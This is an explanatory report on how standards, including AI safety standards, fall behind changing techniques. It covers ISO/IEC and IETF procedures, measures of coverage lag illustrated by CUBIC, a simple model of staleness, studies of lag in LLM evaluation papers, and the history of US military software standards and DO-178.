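# How fast AI safety standards go stale as techniques change

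## What standards are and how they go stale

A technical standard is a published document that sets requirements or guidance for a product or an activity. There are standards for the pitch of a screw thread, the format of an email and the steps of a safety review. They are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding. AI safety standards set out how a developer should test an AI system, protect it from attack and keep records of its behaviour. Committees take months or years to write a standard, and engineers keep changing their techniques during that time and after it is published. A technique is any way of building, testing, attacking or protecting a system, such as object-oriented programming, cloud hosting or reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding the behaviour its developers want). A standard goes stale when its text no longer fits current techniques.

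Standards go stale partly because of what they are. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) define a standard in their drafting rules as a document that is based on consensus, is approved by a recognised body and serves "common and repeated use". They add that it should build on the consolidated results of science, technology and experience. A committee can only consolidate what people have already tried, so even a good standard describes the recent past.

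### The bodies that write standards

ISO and IEC are private organisations in which national delegations have equal votes. They run a joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42, which the policy brief *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) rates as the most active international body in the field. In Europe, CEN and CENELEC are writing the standards meant to support the EU's AI Act, and have run late. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standardises the protocols that computers use to exchange data over the internet. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes frameworks and guidelines, including an AI Risk Management Framework. Industry groups write standards for their own trades. For example, the payment card companies have a council that sets security requirements for shops that take cards.

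Members set the agenda at ISO and IEC, according to the same policy brief. Work begins when they propose a project and vote for it. A new technique therefore gets a standard only after someone with access to a committee has noticed it and persuaded other members to support a project.

### From proposal to publication

Standards bodies follow different procedures, but AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* finds six stages common to all of them, beginning with a proposal that must be accepted. The ISO/IEC (2026) rules, in force since October 2026, show in detail how the stages work.

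A national body or another eligible proposer submits a form proposing a project, and the committee votes on it, by default over twelve weeks. Two-thirds of the participating members who vote must support the project, and at least four or five of them must also promise to provide experts. A working group then writes a draft. The committee comments on it for at least eight weeks, and further drafts follow until the chair judges that there is consensus. Consensus doesn't require unanimity, but it does require that no important interest still opposes the draft on a matter of substance. All national bodies then vote on an enquiry draft for twelve weeks. The draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If the committee wants technical changes after that, it normally sends out a final draft for a six-week vote.

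On the full route, these voting and comment periods add up to 38 weeks, not counting drafting, which usually takes far longer. The final vote matters most for staleness because nobody may change the technical content at that point and any comments wait for the next review. A technique that becomes widely used during those last months therefore cannot be added. A deadline does limit delay, since a project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months is automatically cancelled, with one possible extension of up to twelve months.

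A committee in a hurry can publish a Technical Specification instead of a full standard when a subject is still developing, or a Publicly Available Specification when the market has an urgent need. A Publicly Available Specification requires only a simple majority in an eight-week ballot, and it lapses after six years at most unless the committee converts it into another type of document. A Technical Report contains information but no requirements. Technical Reports are a form of what is often called interim guidance, the non-binding papers, profiles and reports that appear before a full standard covers a technique.

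After publication, the committee has to keep the document up to date. Every standard has a stability date, until which users can expect it to stay the same. For a first edition, this date is at most five years after publication. The committee must then confirm, revise, amend or withdraw the document. Each confirmation can last up to twelve years, and there is no limit on how many a document can have. ISO (2026) told its members that this system will replace the older systematic reviews from May 2027. A committee may also start a revision at any time, but it cannot add new facts as a correction, because corrections are only for errors and ambiguities, and information that has become outdated counts as neither.

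The IETF has fewer levels. *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), a draft that consolidates the organisation's rules, describes two, Proposed Standard and Internet Standard. It also describes a separate label, "Historic", for specifications that have been replaced by something newer or are obsolete for another reason. A new version of an established standard has to go through the whole process as if it were a new specification.

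### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

According to the ISO/IEC drafting rules, a standard imposes no obligation by itself, but legislation or a contract can create one by referring to the standard.

In the United States, *Circular A-119*, a policy of the White House budget office (OMB), steers federal agencies towards private-sector standards. OMB's stated aim is to minimise reliance on government-unique standards wherever an existing one would serve, and a 1995 law, the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act, gives the policy a statutory basis. The Office of the Federal Register's *Incorporation By Reference* explains that agencies can also, with official approval, make an outside document part of the Code of Federal Regulations by citing it. The EU's harmonised standards are less binding. Once the EU's Official Journal cites one, a company that follows it is presumed to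 comply with the law. A company may choose another way to comply, but must then show that it does.

Contracts can make a standard binding without legislation. A shop that wants to accept cards, for example, has to agree to the card industry's security requirements. Certification adds a third party, an auditor who checks an organisation against a standard and issues a certificate. Once large customers refuse to buy without a certificate, a voluntary standard becomes nearly mandatory for their suppliers.

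Under the ISO/IEC drafting rules, a reference with a date means only that edition, while a reference without a date means the latest one. A law or contract that cites a dated edition can therefore keep it in force long after the committee has replaced it.

### Four ways of drafting a requirement

The most basic choice in writing a standard is whether to specify a product's design or its performance. In an example from the ISO/IEC rules, a committee can require that a table have four wooden legs, or it can require that the table pass certain tests of stability and strength. The rules call for the second approach wherever possible because it leaves more room for technical development.

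That gives two drafting styles, and safety standards use two more. A prescriptive standard names the techniques or settings to use. An outcome-based standard states a result to achieve and measure, and leaves the means open. A process-based standard lists activities an organisation must carry out, such as risk assessment, review and record-keeping. An assurance-argument-based standard requires the developer to argue, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough. The document that sets out this argument for one system in one setting is called a safety case.

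Suppose a company lets an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, work on its computers, and the hazard is that the agent destroys the company's data. Each style leads to a different (invented) requirement:

| Style | Requirement | What an assessor looks at |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | The agent shall have read-only access to the main database. | The access settings |
| Outcome-based | The agent shall cause no permanent loss of data in 10,000 runs of the specified test. | The test results |
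| Process-based | Before each release, the developer shall assess how the agent could destroy data, and shall record the risks, the measures taken and the name of the reviewer. | The records |
| Assurance-argument-based | The developer shall present an argument, with evidence, that the risk of this agent permanently destroying data at this company is acceptably low. | The reasoning and the evidence behind it |

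Standards often mix the styles, partly because specifying outcomes has drawbacks. ISO/IEC warn that testing for performance can be complicated, costly and slow, and that drafters may leave out a feature that matters. They also insist that every requirement be objectively verifiable, and ban phrases such as "sufficiently strong". Where no good test exists, a committee has to specify something else it can check. ISO/IEC allow it to name a material or product in that case, but recommend adding that anything proved equally suitable is also acceptable.

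### Three ways to go stale

The first way a standard can go stale is by failing to cover a new hazard. A landlord's fire rules written before bicycles had batteries don't cover charging an e-bike in the stairwell. Even if every tenant follows them, the building is less safe than it was before e-bikes.

A standard can also forbid or obstruct a better technique. A clinic requires its staff to send test results by fax, which was once the most private way available. Encrypted messaging would now be safer and faster, but a nurse who uses it breaks the rule.

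The third kind is harder to notice because people can comply perfectly without making anything safer. For example, a night guard has to sign a log every hour beside the back door of a warehouse. Builders bricked up that door two years ago and put in a new one on the other side, but the guard still signs every hour where the old door was.

In all three cases the rule made sense when it was written, and then circumstances changed. That separates staleness from bad drafting. If the warehouse never had a back door, the log was useless from its first day, and revising the rule more often would not have fixed the drafting. The two can be hard to tell apart when a weakness is discovered late. Suppose a standard requires an encryption method that nobody can break at the time, and ten years later somebody can. That standard has gone stale, because attacks are techniques too. If researchers had already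 published the attack when the committee voted, the standard was poor from the start.

A standard's age alone doesn't show whether it is stale. A rule that stairs must have a handrail may be a century old and still sound, since neither stairs nor people have changed much. This is why ISO/IEC let a committee confirm an old document without changing it. But outsiders can't tell whether the committee confirmed it after a careful review or out of inertia.

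### The pacing problem

The general argument that law and standards fall behind technology goes by the name of the pacing problem. In ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), the law professor Gary Marchant described it as a situation in which "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

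1. Engineers change their techniques often, and nobody can reliably predict which new ones will catch on.
2. Agreeing on a rule takes time, because the people it affects need to read drafts, object and vote.
3. A published rule stays as it is until somebody takes a revision through a similar procedure.
4. The wording of the rule depends on the techniques its drafters knew.

If all four hold, rules and practice drift apart, and they drift further wherever techniques change faster than committees can revise.

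How quickly techniques change varies widely between fields, as the handrail example suggests. The slowness of agreement and revision is easier to establish, since much of it is built into the procedures of ISO, IEC and the IETF. The dependence on known techniques is the most open to challenge, because drafters can write requirements that don't mention any technique. A requirement about permanent loss of data, for example, might apply just as well to an agent that nobody has built yet. The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses doubts that this is enough. She argues that technology-neutral drafting may deal properly with existing technologies but is ineffective once technology changes, and that what matters is whether the wider legal system keeps treating new technologies fairly and effectively. The invented requirement above supports her view to some extent, because its wording is neutral but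 its 10,000 test runs were designed with a certain kind of agent in mind.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, rejects the claim that the gap does harm, at least for most legislation. He accepts that rulemaking has become so burdened with procedure that agencies avoid updating their rules, which lawyers call ossification. But he concludes that lawmakers should stop trying to keep up with technology, because the general law of contract, fraud and compensation for harm already applies to new inventions and lasts longer than rules tailored to them. His argument is more persuasive for statutes than for technical standards. A court can decide after an accident whether a developer was careless, but a developer who wants to prevent the accident has to know beforehand which tests to run.

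### Standardising too early

Publishing sooner would narrow the gap, but it carries a risk. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Pacing Problem Unplugged* describes an "information problem" for regulators, because they need time to learn what an innovation is and whether it will last. If they write rules as soon as it appears, the innovation may fizzle out and waste their effort, or the rules may be too weak or too strict. Dickinson adds that premature regulation can lock in early designs, discourage experiments and protect the companies that got there first. Standards can lock in an immature practice because auditors who have trained on it and companies that have paid for certificates in it have a reason not to change it.

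The writer David Collingridge called the same problem a "dilemma of control". He argued that "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and that by the time the need is apparent, change has become expensive and slow (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018).

Standards bodies guard against haste in different ways. ISO and IEC let a committee study an emerging technology as a preliminary item, without target dates, for up to 24 months. At the IETF, a specification can usually become a Proposed Standard before anyone has used it, but it must stay at that level for at least six months, and promotion to Internet Standard requires at least two independent implementations that work together and widespread deployment. Salz and Bradner acknowledge that these requirements conflict with the need for timely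 standards when networking technology develops so rapidly. Learning whether a technique works takes time, so a body that waits for experience will always publish after the technique has spread.

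## How to measure the delay between a technique and its standard

The lag between a technique and its standard depends on which dates one compares. Four dates are worth recording: when the technique was invented, when it came into wide use, when the first interim guidance on it appeared, and when the first standard addressing it came into force. Coverage lag is the time from wide use to the first standard in force. Counting from invention would be unfair to standards committees, because most inventions never catch on.

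Coverage lag has three parts:

- **Waiting time** runs from wide adoption until somebody starts a draft.
- **Drafting time** runs from the first draft, or the formal start of the project, until publication.
- **Time to take effect** runs from publication until the document is in force. For a voluntary standard this is normally zero, but a law or contract can set a later date.

Suppose hospitals start using AI widely to transcribe consultations in January 2020. A committee begins drafting a standard in January 2023 and publishes it in January 2026, and a regulator makes it compulsory from January 2027. The coverage lag is seven years, of which drafting takes three, so faster drafting alone could not reduce the lag below four years.

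The same method works for techniques that a standard ought to drop. The withdrawal lag is the time from the first public evidence that a technique is unsafe or useless until standards stop allowing or requiring it.

### A worked example: CUBIC

CUBIC is an algorithm that prevents computers from overloading the internet. A computer sending a large file must limit how much data it sends before it receives confirmation that earlier data has arrived. Under the older standards for TCP, the protocol that carries much of the internet's traffic, the sender raises that limit at a constant rate. CUBIC raises it along a cubic curve, which works better on fast connections over long distances.

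Huitema (2021), in *Evaluation of a Sample of RFCs Produced in 2018*, dates CUBIC to 2005 and writes that Linux implemented it soon afterwards. Its predecessor, BIC-TCP, had been a Linux default since 2005, according to a draft of *CUBIC for Fast Long-Distance Networks* (Rhee, 2016), and CUBIC is usually said to have replaced it in 2006. The IETF's 2018 version confirms that Linux adopted both algorithms as defaults but gives no year, so the starting date for the delay is the least certain date in the example.

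| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2005 | Researchers define CUBIC |
| 2006 (usual date) | Linux makes CUBIC its default |
| February 2007 | First draft for the IETF |
| August 2008 | A further draft |
| September 2014 | A new draft, which eventually leads to publication |
| June 2015 | An IETF working group adopts the draft |
| February 2018 | The IETF publishes it as RFC 8312, for information only |
| August 2023 | The IETF publishes RFC 9438, a Proposed Standard |

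The IETF publishes its documents as numbered RFCs ("Requests for Comments"), only some of which are standards. RFC 8312 was not a standard, so it counts as interim guidance, and it appeared more than eleven years after Linux adopted CUBIC, the algorithm it describes. The first standard for CUBIC was RFC 9438, *CUBIC for Fast and Long-Distance Networks* by Xu, Ha and colleagues. By then CUBIC was the default in Linux, Windows and Apple's systems. The coverage lag was about 17 years.

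Splitting those 17 years into waiting time and drafting time is harder, because the work started more than once. *CUBIC for Fast Long-Distance Networks* (Rhee, Xu and Ha, 2007) was the first draft, written within about a year of adoption. IETF drafts lapse after six months unless somebody renews them. Rhee (2008) was still posting new versions the following year, but none of these early drafts became an RFC. If drafting began in 2007, the waiting lasted about a year at most and the drafting more than 16 years. If it began with the 2014 draft, the waiting lasted about eight years and the drafting almost nine. It is best to report both dates, because the successful effort began in 2014 but someone had already asked for a specification in 2007.

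The drafters told Huitema that the document was a low priority because several operating systems already ran CUBIC and research papers described it. At one point only one drafter was actively working on it. Disagreement over the algorithm had little to do with the delay. Several operating systems picked up bug fixes from the draft and the RFC that they could have had earlier. Still, the 17-year lag clearly didn't prevent the technique from being used. Coverage lag measures how long people went without a standard, but it doesn't measure how much harm that did.

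### How long drafting takes

The IETF is the easiest body to study because it keeps public records of every draft. In *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (2021), McQuistin, Karan and colleagues used records for 5,707 RFCs published since 2001. They report that the average time from first draft to publication rose from 469 days for RFCs published in 2001 to 1,170 days, or about three years and two months, for those published in 2020. However, their graph of the same data plots medians.

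McQuistin and colleagues link the slowdown to growing complexity. Recent RFCs went through more drafts, cited and amended more previous documents, and placed more requirements on implementers. The number of emails held steady at around 130,000 a year while the number of RFCs fell, so each document now takes more discussion. Growing complexity could explain this, but so could a community that has become more argumentative.

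Huitema looked at far fewer documents in more detail. He drew 20 RFCs at random from 2018 and traced each one from its first draft. Those that went through the IETF's own process took an average of 1,200 days, about three years and four months. They spent an average of 999 days in working groups, 110 in the wider IETF review and 104 in editing. One editing step, AUTH48, is named for the 48 hours authors were supposed to need to approve the final text. It took an average of 39 days across the full sample.

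Formal votes and reviews are a small part of the delay, at least at the IETF. Halving the review period would save about two months out of 40. Most of the time is spent getting a working group to agree. Across the sample, about nine months of it passed before a working group adopted the draft.

Some documents were actively developed during their years in a working group, while others were mostly idle. Version 1.3 of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, took 1,576 days. In that time, participants built and tested several implementations, researchers formally verified the design, and trials on real networks exposed problems when the text was almost ready. A faster process would probably have produced a worse protocol. By contrast, a document advising against two obsolete encryption methods waited for most of 280 days while the IETF's leadership decided what status to give an older document,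 and for a while nobody was pushing for a decision.

A long drafting time doesn't always mean that a standard has fallen behind. One specification for data-centre networks took a long time because, its drafters told Huitema, industry was slow to adopt the technology. But a specification that lets browsers keep two-way connections open over a newer version of the web's transfer protocol took less than a year, and both Firefox and Chrome implemented it.

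Huitema also sampled 20 RFCs from 1998 and 20 from 2008. The median delay rose from 365 days in 1998 to 1,081 in 2008 and 1,221 in 2018, so most of the slowdown happened in the first decade. IETF meetings were much bigger in 1998, with about eight attendees per RFC published that year, compared with five in 2018. Huitema considers this ratio only a vague indication of how much attention each document got. His medians are also rough because each is based on only 20 documents, but his 2018 figure is close to what McQuistin and colleagues found for 2020 in a much larger set.

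ISO and IEC allow a project six years before the final vote if it uses the whole preliminary stage and its one extension. ISO/IEC 23894, their guidance on managing AI risk, came out in February 2023 after a reported four to five years of work. If that is right, the committee started before most people had heard of large language models.

### How long standards last

After a standard is published, the age of its text depends on how often the committee revises it. *Factors Influencing the Lifetime of Telecommunication and Information Technology Standards* (Blind, 2007) used PERINORM, a database that the German, French and British standards bodies maintain, and found that standards had shorter lives where technology was changing faster. So committees do respond to technical change, but this finding doesn't show whether they respond quickly enough.

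*Essential Patents and Standard Dynamics* (Baron, Blind and Pohlmann, 2011) used the same database to follow 6,296 international standards in computing and telecommunications. The average version lasted 3.5 years and the average standard 3.72 years. These figures are too low because they count only documents that had gone out of force by November 2010, leaving out the surviving ones that would raise the averages.

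A survival analysis avoids the problem by including documents still in force. For each age, it estimates the share of versions that last at least that long. Fewer than half of the versions from JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee that includes the AI subcommittee SC 42, stayed in force for more than three years. At ITU-T, the United Nations body for telecommunications standards, well over 90% did. Baron and colleagues did not count amendments, so a body that tends to amend texts instead of issuing new versions will look more static than it is.

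Baron and colleagues also distinguish two ways a version can end. In an **upgrade**, the committee issues a new version of the same standard, usually compatible with the old one. In 2000, for example, ISO and IEC issued a new version of the MPEG-2 video standard that included four years of corrections and amendments, and existing discs and players kept working. In a **replacement**, the standard ends without a new version, which they take as a sign that a different technology has made it obsolete. Mobile phone networks went through such a change when UMTS, which uses a very different coding technology, followed GSM, although the two sets of standards coexisted for years.

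Upgrades are much more common. A later paper by Baron, Blind and Pohlmann, also called *Essential Patents and Standard Dynamics*, covers 3,551 standards and 4,671 versions of them. By 2010 the standards bodies had withdrawn 37% of the versions but only 10% of the standards. Replacement became more likely as inventors filed more patents in the field after the last release, especially for older standards. Each change to another standard that the text referred to was also associated with a replacement rate about 58% higher, so a standard can go stale because other standards change.

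Some standards can't be followed without using patented technology. Standards bodies replaced these about 60% less often than other standards, after allowing for differences in field and age, but upgraded them more often. *Essential patents and standard dynamics* (Baron, Pohlmann and Blind, 2016), the published version of the work, reports the same contrast. Patent owners earn money while a standard lasts, so they have a reason to improve it and to block a successor that would leave their patents out. The studies can't fully separate this explanation from the possibility that companies patent around standards they already expect to last.

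A recent edition date is weak evidence that a standard is current. A committee may revise a standard every three years and still base it on the same outdated technique. One has to read the new edition to see whether it addresses the technique in question.

### A simple model of staleness

A simple model can combine drafting time and revision interval. Suppose major changes in technique occur at random, on average *r* times a year. A committee takes *D* years to draft each edition and publishes a new one every *R* years. Assume the committee knows about every change up to the day drafting starts and learns of none after that.

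On the day of publication, the committee's knowledge is already *D* years old. When the edition has been in force for *a* years, the knowledge is *D* + *a* years old. If changes arrive at random, the chance that none has arrived in that time is exp(−*r*(*D* + *a*)). Averaging this over the whole life of the edition, from *a* = 0 to *a* = *R*, gives the chance that the text in force at a random moment has missed no major change:

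exp(−*rD*) × (1 − exp(−*rR*)) / (*rR*)

The table gives the result for three committees and three rates of change. Three years of drafting is close to the IETF's recent figures, and five years is the longest ISO and IEC allow between publishing a first edition and its stability date.

| Drafting time and revision interval | One major change every five years | One every two years | One every year |
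|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years, 5 years | 35% | 8% | 1% |
| 1 year, 2 years | 67% | 38% | 16% |
| 6 months, 6 months | 86% | 69% | 48% |

In a field that changes every five years, a standard written on the slowest schedule in the table has a fair chance of being up to date. In a field that changes every year, it has almost no chance, and even a standard written on the fastest schedule is out of date more than half the time.

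The average age of the committee's knowledge is *D* + *R*/2, the drafting time plus half the revision interval, because a reader who picks up the standard at a random moment finds it halfway through its life on average. On the slowest schedule, that is five and a half years. Cutting a year from drafting lowers the average age by a year, while cutting a year from the revision interval lowers it by six months. Even if the committee issued a new edition every day, a three-year drafting time would leave only a 5% chance that the standard was up to date with yearly changes.

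Several of the model's assumptions are wrong in ways that matter. The most pessimistic is that nothing learned after drafting starts gets into the standard. In practice, committees add material as they draft, and ISO and IEC fix the technical content only at the final vote. If the content is fixed six months before publication and the standard is revised every five years, the chance rises from 35% to 57% for the slow-moving field and from 1% to 12% for the fast-moving one. However, late additions can restart arguments and lengthen the drafting.

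The model overstates how current a standard is, because it counts each revision as catching every earlier change. It also has each edition take effect at once, so *D* has to include any transition period. Finally, changes in the model arrive at random at a steady average rate, but in practice they often come in bunches. Bunching leaves longer quiet periods, which makes it more likely that a text has missed nothing, but a text that does miss changes can miss several at once.

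In the model, every major change also damages the text, but the actual damage depends on how the committee drafted its requirements. If only one change in five affects the wording, yearly changes have the same effect as one change every five years, and the slowest committee's chance rises from 1% to 35%. Better drafting can therefore help as much as a much faster procedure. Nobody has a reliable value of *r* for AI safety, so the percentages are useful for comparing schedules but not as forecasts.

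### Measuring delay in technological change

In the model, how stale a standard is depends on the rate of change multiplied by the time. Measuring the delay only in months therefore misses differences between standards of the same age. For example, two standards may both be three years old, but the techniques behind one may have stayed the same while those behind the other have changed three times.

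Researchers who study AI evaluations have faced the same problem, because developers replace models faster than journals publish papers about them. Their data come from papers, not standards, but committees are supposed to build on published results, so even a new standard can be outdated if its evidence is old. Three studies from 2026 measure the delay in different units.

Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, collected 1,845 publications that evaluated large language models and counted the days from the release of the newest model in each to the paper's appearance. The median was 246 days in 2023, 557 in 2025 and 531 in 2026. She then checked whether the developer had already released a successor to that model when the paper appeared. Among papers for which she could identify a successor, it was already out for 69% in 2023 and 97% in 2026. The delay had stopped growing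 in days, but more technological change was taking place during it.

Gabashvili points out that a newer model doesn't make the older result wrong, and it may not even do better on the task in question. Her way of finding papers also changed, which may account for part of the trend. Most of the 2023 papers came from existing reviews, while nearly all of the 2026 papers came from her own searches. Her finding about where the time went is similar to what happened with CUBIC. Among journal articles that appeared after a successor's release, 81% were already behind when the journal received them, so faster peer review could have helped only a minority.

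Another weakness of measuring age in months is that the average age of the models in papers rises even if researchers don't change their habits, because models keep getting older after developers stop updating them. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, tried to separate this ageing from researchers' choices. They mapped 11,628 medical records and could calculate a delay for about half of them. The average delay between a model's release and the study grew from 1.33 quarters in early 2023 to 6.08 in mid-2026, or from about four months to eighteen. It would have reached 10.92 quarters if researchers had kept to the mix of models they used in 2023. Their move to newer models offset only 56% of the ageing.

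Randomised trials, the strongest type of medical evidence, used older models than most other studies. This was because 62% of trials tested a model family its developer had discontinued, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still under development, trials were no further behind than other studies, even though trials take a long time. Only 22 trials tested such a family, so this comparison is uncertain. Bin Tareaf and colleagues also measured the delay in generations instead of quarters, and found trials 2.81 generations behind the newest models and preprints 1.73. Both measures ranked the types of study in roughly the same order.

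Some releases are bigger steps than others, which a count of generations misses. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measures the gap in capability instead. It uses an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmark results into one score, with GPT-5 set at 150. For each paper, it subtracts the score of the best model the paper tested from the score of the best model publicly available at the time of testing. The median gap across 12,668 papers was 10.45 points, and it grew by about four points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

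The size of that gap depends heavily on the assumed testing date. Only 18% of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could read state when the testing took place, and for the rest they assume it was 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, the median gap was 3.52 points. Under other assumptions about the date, the overall figure ranges from 3.83 to 14.84. The gap is above zero in all of these versions, so the claim that papers test models behind the frontier is solid, even though the size of the gap is uncertain.

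Counting changes of technique measures a safety standard's delay better than capability points, which are probably the wrong unit. A model can gain ten points without any change in how developers build or protect it, and a standard's tests may still work, but giving a model of the same capability access to a company's files can immediately make those tests useless. The count involves listing the changes that came into wide use after the committee froze its text and checking, for each, whether the requirements still make sense. This takes more judgement than subtracting two dates, so the dates should be published alongside the count.

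### Biases in the measurements

The most serious bias comes from leaving out techniques that have no standard. A researcher who averages only completed lags omits them, which makes the average too short. Before 2023, any such average would have omitted CUBIC, despite its lag of more than 16 years. To avoid this bias, a researcher can start from a list of techniques instead of a list of standards, and record each technique without a standard as having a lag of at least the time elapsed so far. Survival analysis can then include these incomplete lags, as Baron and colleagues did with standards that were still in force.

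If a technique spread in 2024 and has a standard by the end of 2026, the lag can't be more than about three years. Comparing recent techniques with those from the 1990s, and counting only those that already have standards, will therefore make committees seem to have sped up even if they haven't.

Adoption dates are often disputable. CUBIC was the default in Linux long before it was the default in all the major operating systems, and someone who requires the second for wide adoption would measure from a later date and report a shorter lag. Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, so it helps to choose one before looking at the standards, to give a range where the evidence is thin, and not to read much into a difference of a year or two between fields.

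It can also be unclear whether a standard addresses a technique. It should count if it gives a developer who uses the technique a relevant step to take or requirement to meet. A passing mention in an introduction shouldn't count. A requirement may cover a technique without naming it, as a strength test for tables covers materials that didn't exist when the committee wrote it, and the lag is then zero. Someone who searches standards for the names of techniques will therefore find long lags for outcome-based standards that may have worked all along.

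Finally, people tend to study standards that failed badly. CUBIC is a good example partly because its lag is long and its records are complete. Huitema drew it at random, along with the browser specification that took less than a year, and its drafting time, from 2014 to 2018, was about average for the sample. Someone looking for a cautionary tale would have picked only CUBIC. Choosing techniques by a rule, such as taking every method that a standard textbook covers, guards against this bias. Most histories of standards were not compiled that way, so they are better evidence of how long a delay can last than of how long it usually lasts.

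## Software development standards, from military contracts to avionics

Software standards have existed long enough that we can trace a technique from its early use to the day a standard covered it. US military contractors, aircraft makers and medical-device makers all already had standards when programmers changed how they worked. These cases aren't a random sample, and the military one is famous because it went badly.

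### US military software

In the 1970s, the usual plan for a large program was to write down all the requirements, design the program, write the code, and then test it, without returning to an earlier stage. This is called the waterfall model. In iterative development, developers repeat these stages many times. Each pass produces a working version, and users' responses to it shape the next one.

The case for making the waterfall the official method was weak even then. The engineer Winston Royce usually gets the credit for the method, but the National Research Council's *Achieving Effective Acquisition of Information Technology in the Department of Defense* (2010) points out that his 1970 paper described it as common but flawed and recommended doing the work twice. According to *The Waterfall Model*, many readers looked only at his early diagrams, which organisations then copied into their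 standards.

Some defence contractors were already working iteratively. IBM used 45 iterations of about a month each to build a weapons system that linked Navy helicopters to their ships, and delivered it on time and under budget. TRW built a $100 million missile-defence system in five longer iterations.

On 4 June 1985, a new standard for military contracts appeared, the Department of Defense's *Defense System Software Development*, numbered DOD-STD-2167. Contractors read it as requiring a single pass, although one paragraph explicitly allowed several iterations to be in progress at once and noted that phases typically overlap. The trouble came from the rest of the text:

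- **Complete requirements at the start.** In the first of six phases, the contractor had to define a complete set of requirements for each piece of software and present them at a formal review. Once the government approved them, they became a baseline, a version fixed at a specific time. Iterative developers expect to discover many requirements later, when users try an early version.
- **Paperwork for every pass.** The requirements of the standard applied to each iteration. A contractor who planned ten iterations could face ten rounds of documents and reviews, unless the contracting agency used its power to drop some of them.
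- **Top-down design by default.** Contractors had to start with the whole program and break it into ever smaller parts, unless the agency approved another method.

The computer scientist Frederick Brooks chaired a task force for the Defense Science Board, a group of outside advisers. Its 1987 study, quoted by the National Research Council, found that DOD-STD-2167 and a related directive "codify the best 1975 thinking about software". If so, the standard was already ten years out of date when it appeared, and was poor from the start more than it was stale. Its principal drafter later said that he had not heard of iterative development when he wrote it, and that the people he consulted had recommended the waterfall model.

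The 1988 edition of the Department of Defense's *Defense System Software Development*, DOD-STD-2167A, tried to fix the problem by stating in its foreword that contractors could choose their own methods, such as rapid prototyping. It also allowed the activities it listed to overlap and repeat. But the contractor's process still had to fit the contract's schedule of formal reviews, which came in the same sequence as before, and its methods had to support those reviews.

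MIL-STD-498, the Department of Defense's *Software Development and Documentation* (1994), replaced it on 5 December 1994. A briefing from the following month, *Changes from DOD-STD-2167A to MIL-STD-498* (1995), went through the problems one by one. It described the formal reviews as often unproductive "dog and pony shows" that took developers thousands of hours to prepare. The main changes were these:

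| Subject | DOD-STD-2167A | MIL-STD-498 |
|---|---|---|
| Order of work | Activities may overlap and repeat, but must fit the schedule of formal reviews | Activities may happen in any order, and notes explain how each one works when the software has several builds |
| Requirements | Approved as a baseline | May remain incomplete until the final build |
| Reviews | Formal reviews and audits | Frequent, informal discussions of the developer's ordinary working material |
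| Structure of the software | Components divided into smaller components, then units | Units that need not form a hierarchy, and may be classes or objects |
| Records | A series of named documents | Information in any form that people can retrieve and read |

MIL-STD-498 also invoked no other standards. DOD-STD-2167A had relied on a separate standard for its reviews, so rewriting its text alone could not have removed the whole problem.

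No survey establishes when iterative development became common. At least three large defence contractors had used it on major systems by 1985, and counting from then gives a coverage lag of nine and a half years. The lag is under three years if the 1988 disclaimer counts as coverage, and almost zero if counting starts when the wider industry adopted the method in the 1990s. The withdrawal lag is easier to date, because the Defense Science Board published its evidence against single-pass development in September 1987. The standard that encouraged that approach stayed in force for another seven years.

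Even then, old habits persisted after the standard's text had changed. MIL-STD-498 lasted only until 27 May 1998, when the Department of Defense moved to a commercial standard, IEEE/EIA 12207. By 2000 the department's policy was to prefer evolutionary development, in which a system is delivered in stages. But the National Research Council found in 2010 that the oversight rules still prescribed a preliminary and a critical design review for every programme, and put each stage of an evolutionary project through four or five formal decision points. Managers could work iteratively under those rules only through "heroics". In 2018 the Defense Science Board's *Design and Acquisition of Software for Defense Systems* was still urging the department to adopt continuous iterative development. The Defense Innovation Board's *DIB SWAP Supporting Documents* (2019) observed that the 1987 study had "pretty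 much said it all".

### How DO-178 works

Aircraft makers have used the same family of software standards since 1982. RTCA, an American standards body, publishes them as DO-178, and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes identical text as ED-12. Following them is the main way to get regulators to approve an airliner's software, although the standards are not law.

The third edition, DO-178B, appeared in December 1992 and introduced five levels of software. Level A is for software whose failure could cause a crash, and Level E is for software whose failure would have no effect on safety. Developers must meet more objectives at higher levels. The current edition, DO-178C, sets 71 for Level A, 69 for Level B and none for Level E.

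The levels differ in the tests they require. Suppose an alarm should sound when an aircraft is low and its landing gear is up. At Level C, the tests must run every statement in the program at least once, and a single test in which the alarm sounds could be enough for the alarm statement. At Level B, they must also include a case in which the alarm stays silent. At Level A, they must also show that each condition can change the result on its own, which takes three tests: low with the gear up, high with the gear up, and low with the gear down.

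The objectives don't name a programming language or a design method. One requires the finished code to comply with the high-level requirements, which makes as much sense for a program written today as for one written in 1992. But not all the objectives concern results. *Making the Implicit Explicit* presents a preliminary analysis that Holloway did for NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). He judged that 21 of the 71 Level A objectives probably bear directly on whether the software is correct, 36 on how much confidence the evidence deserves, and 14 on the context. DO-178 therefore mixes outcome-based and process-based drafting.

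### Why the core text changed so little

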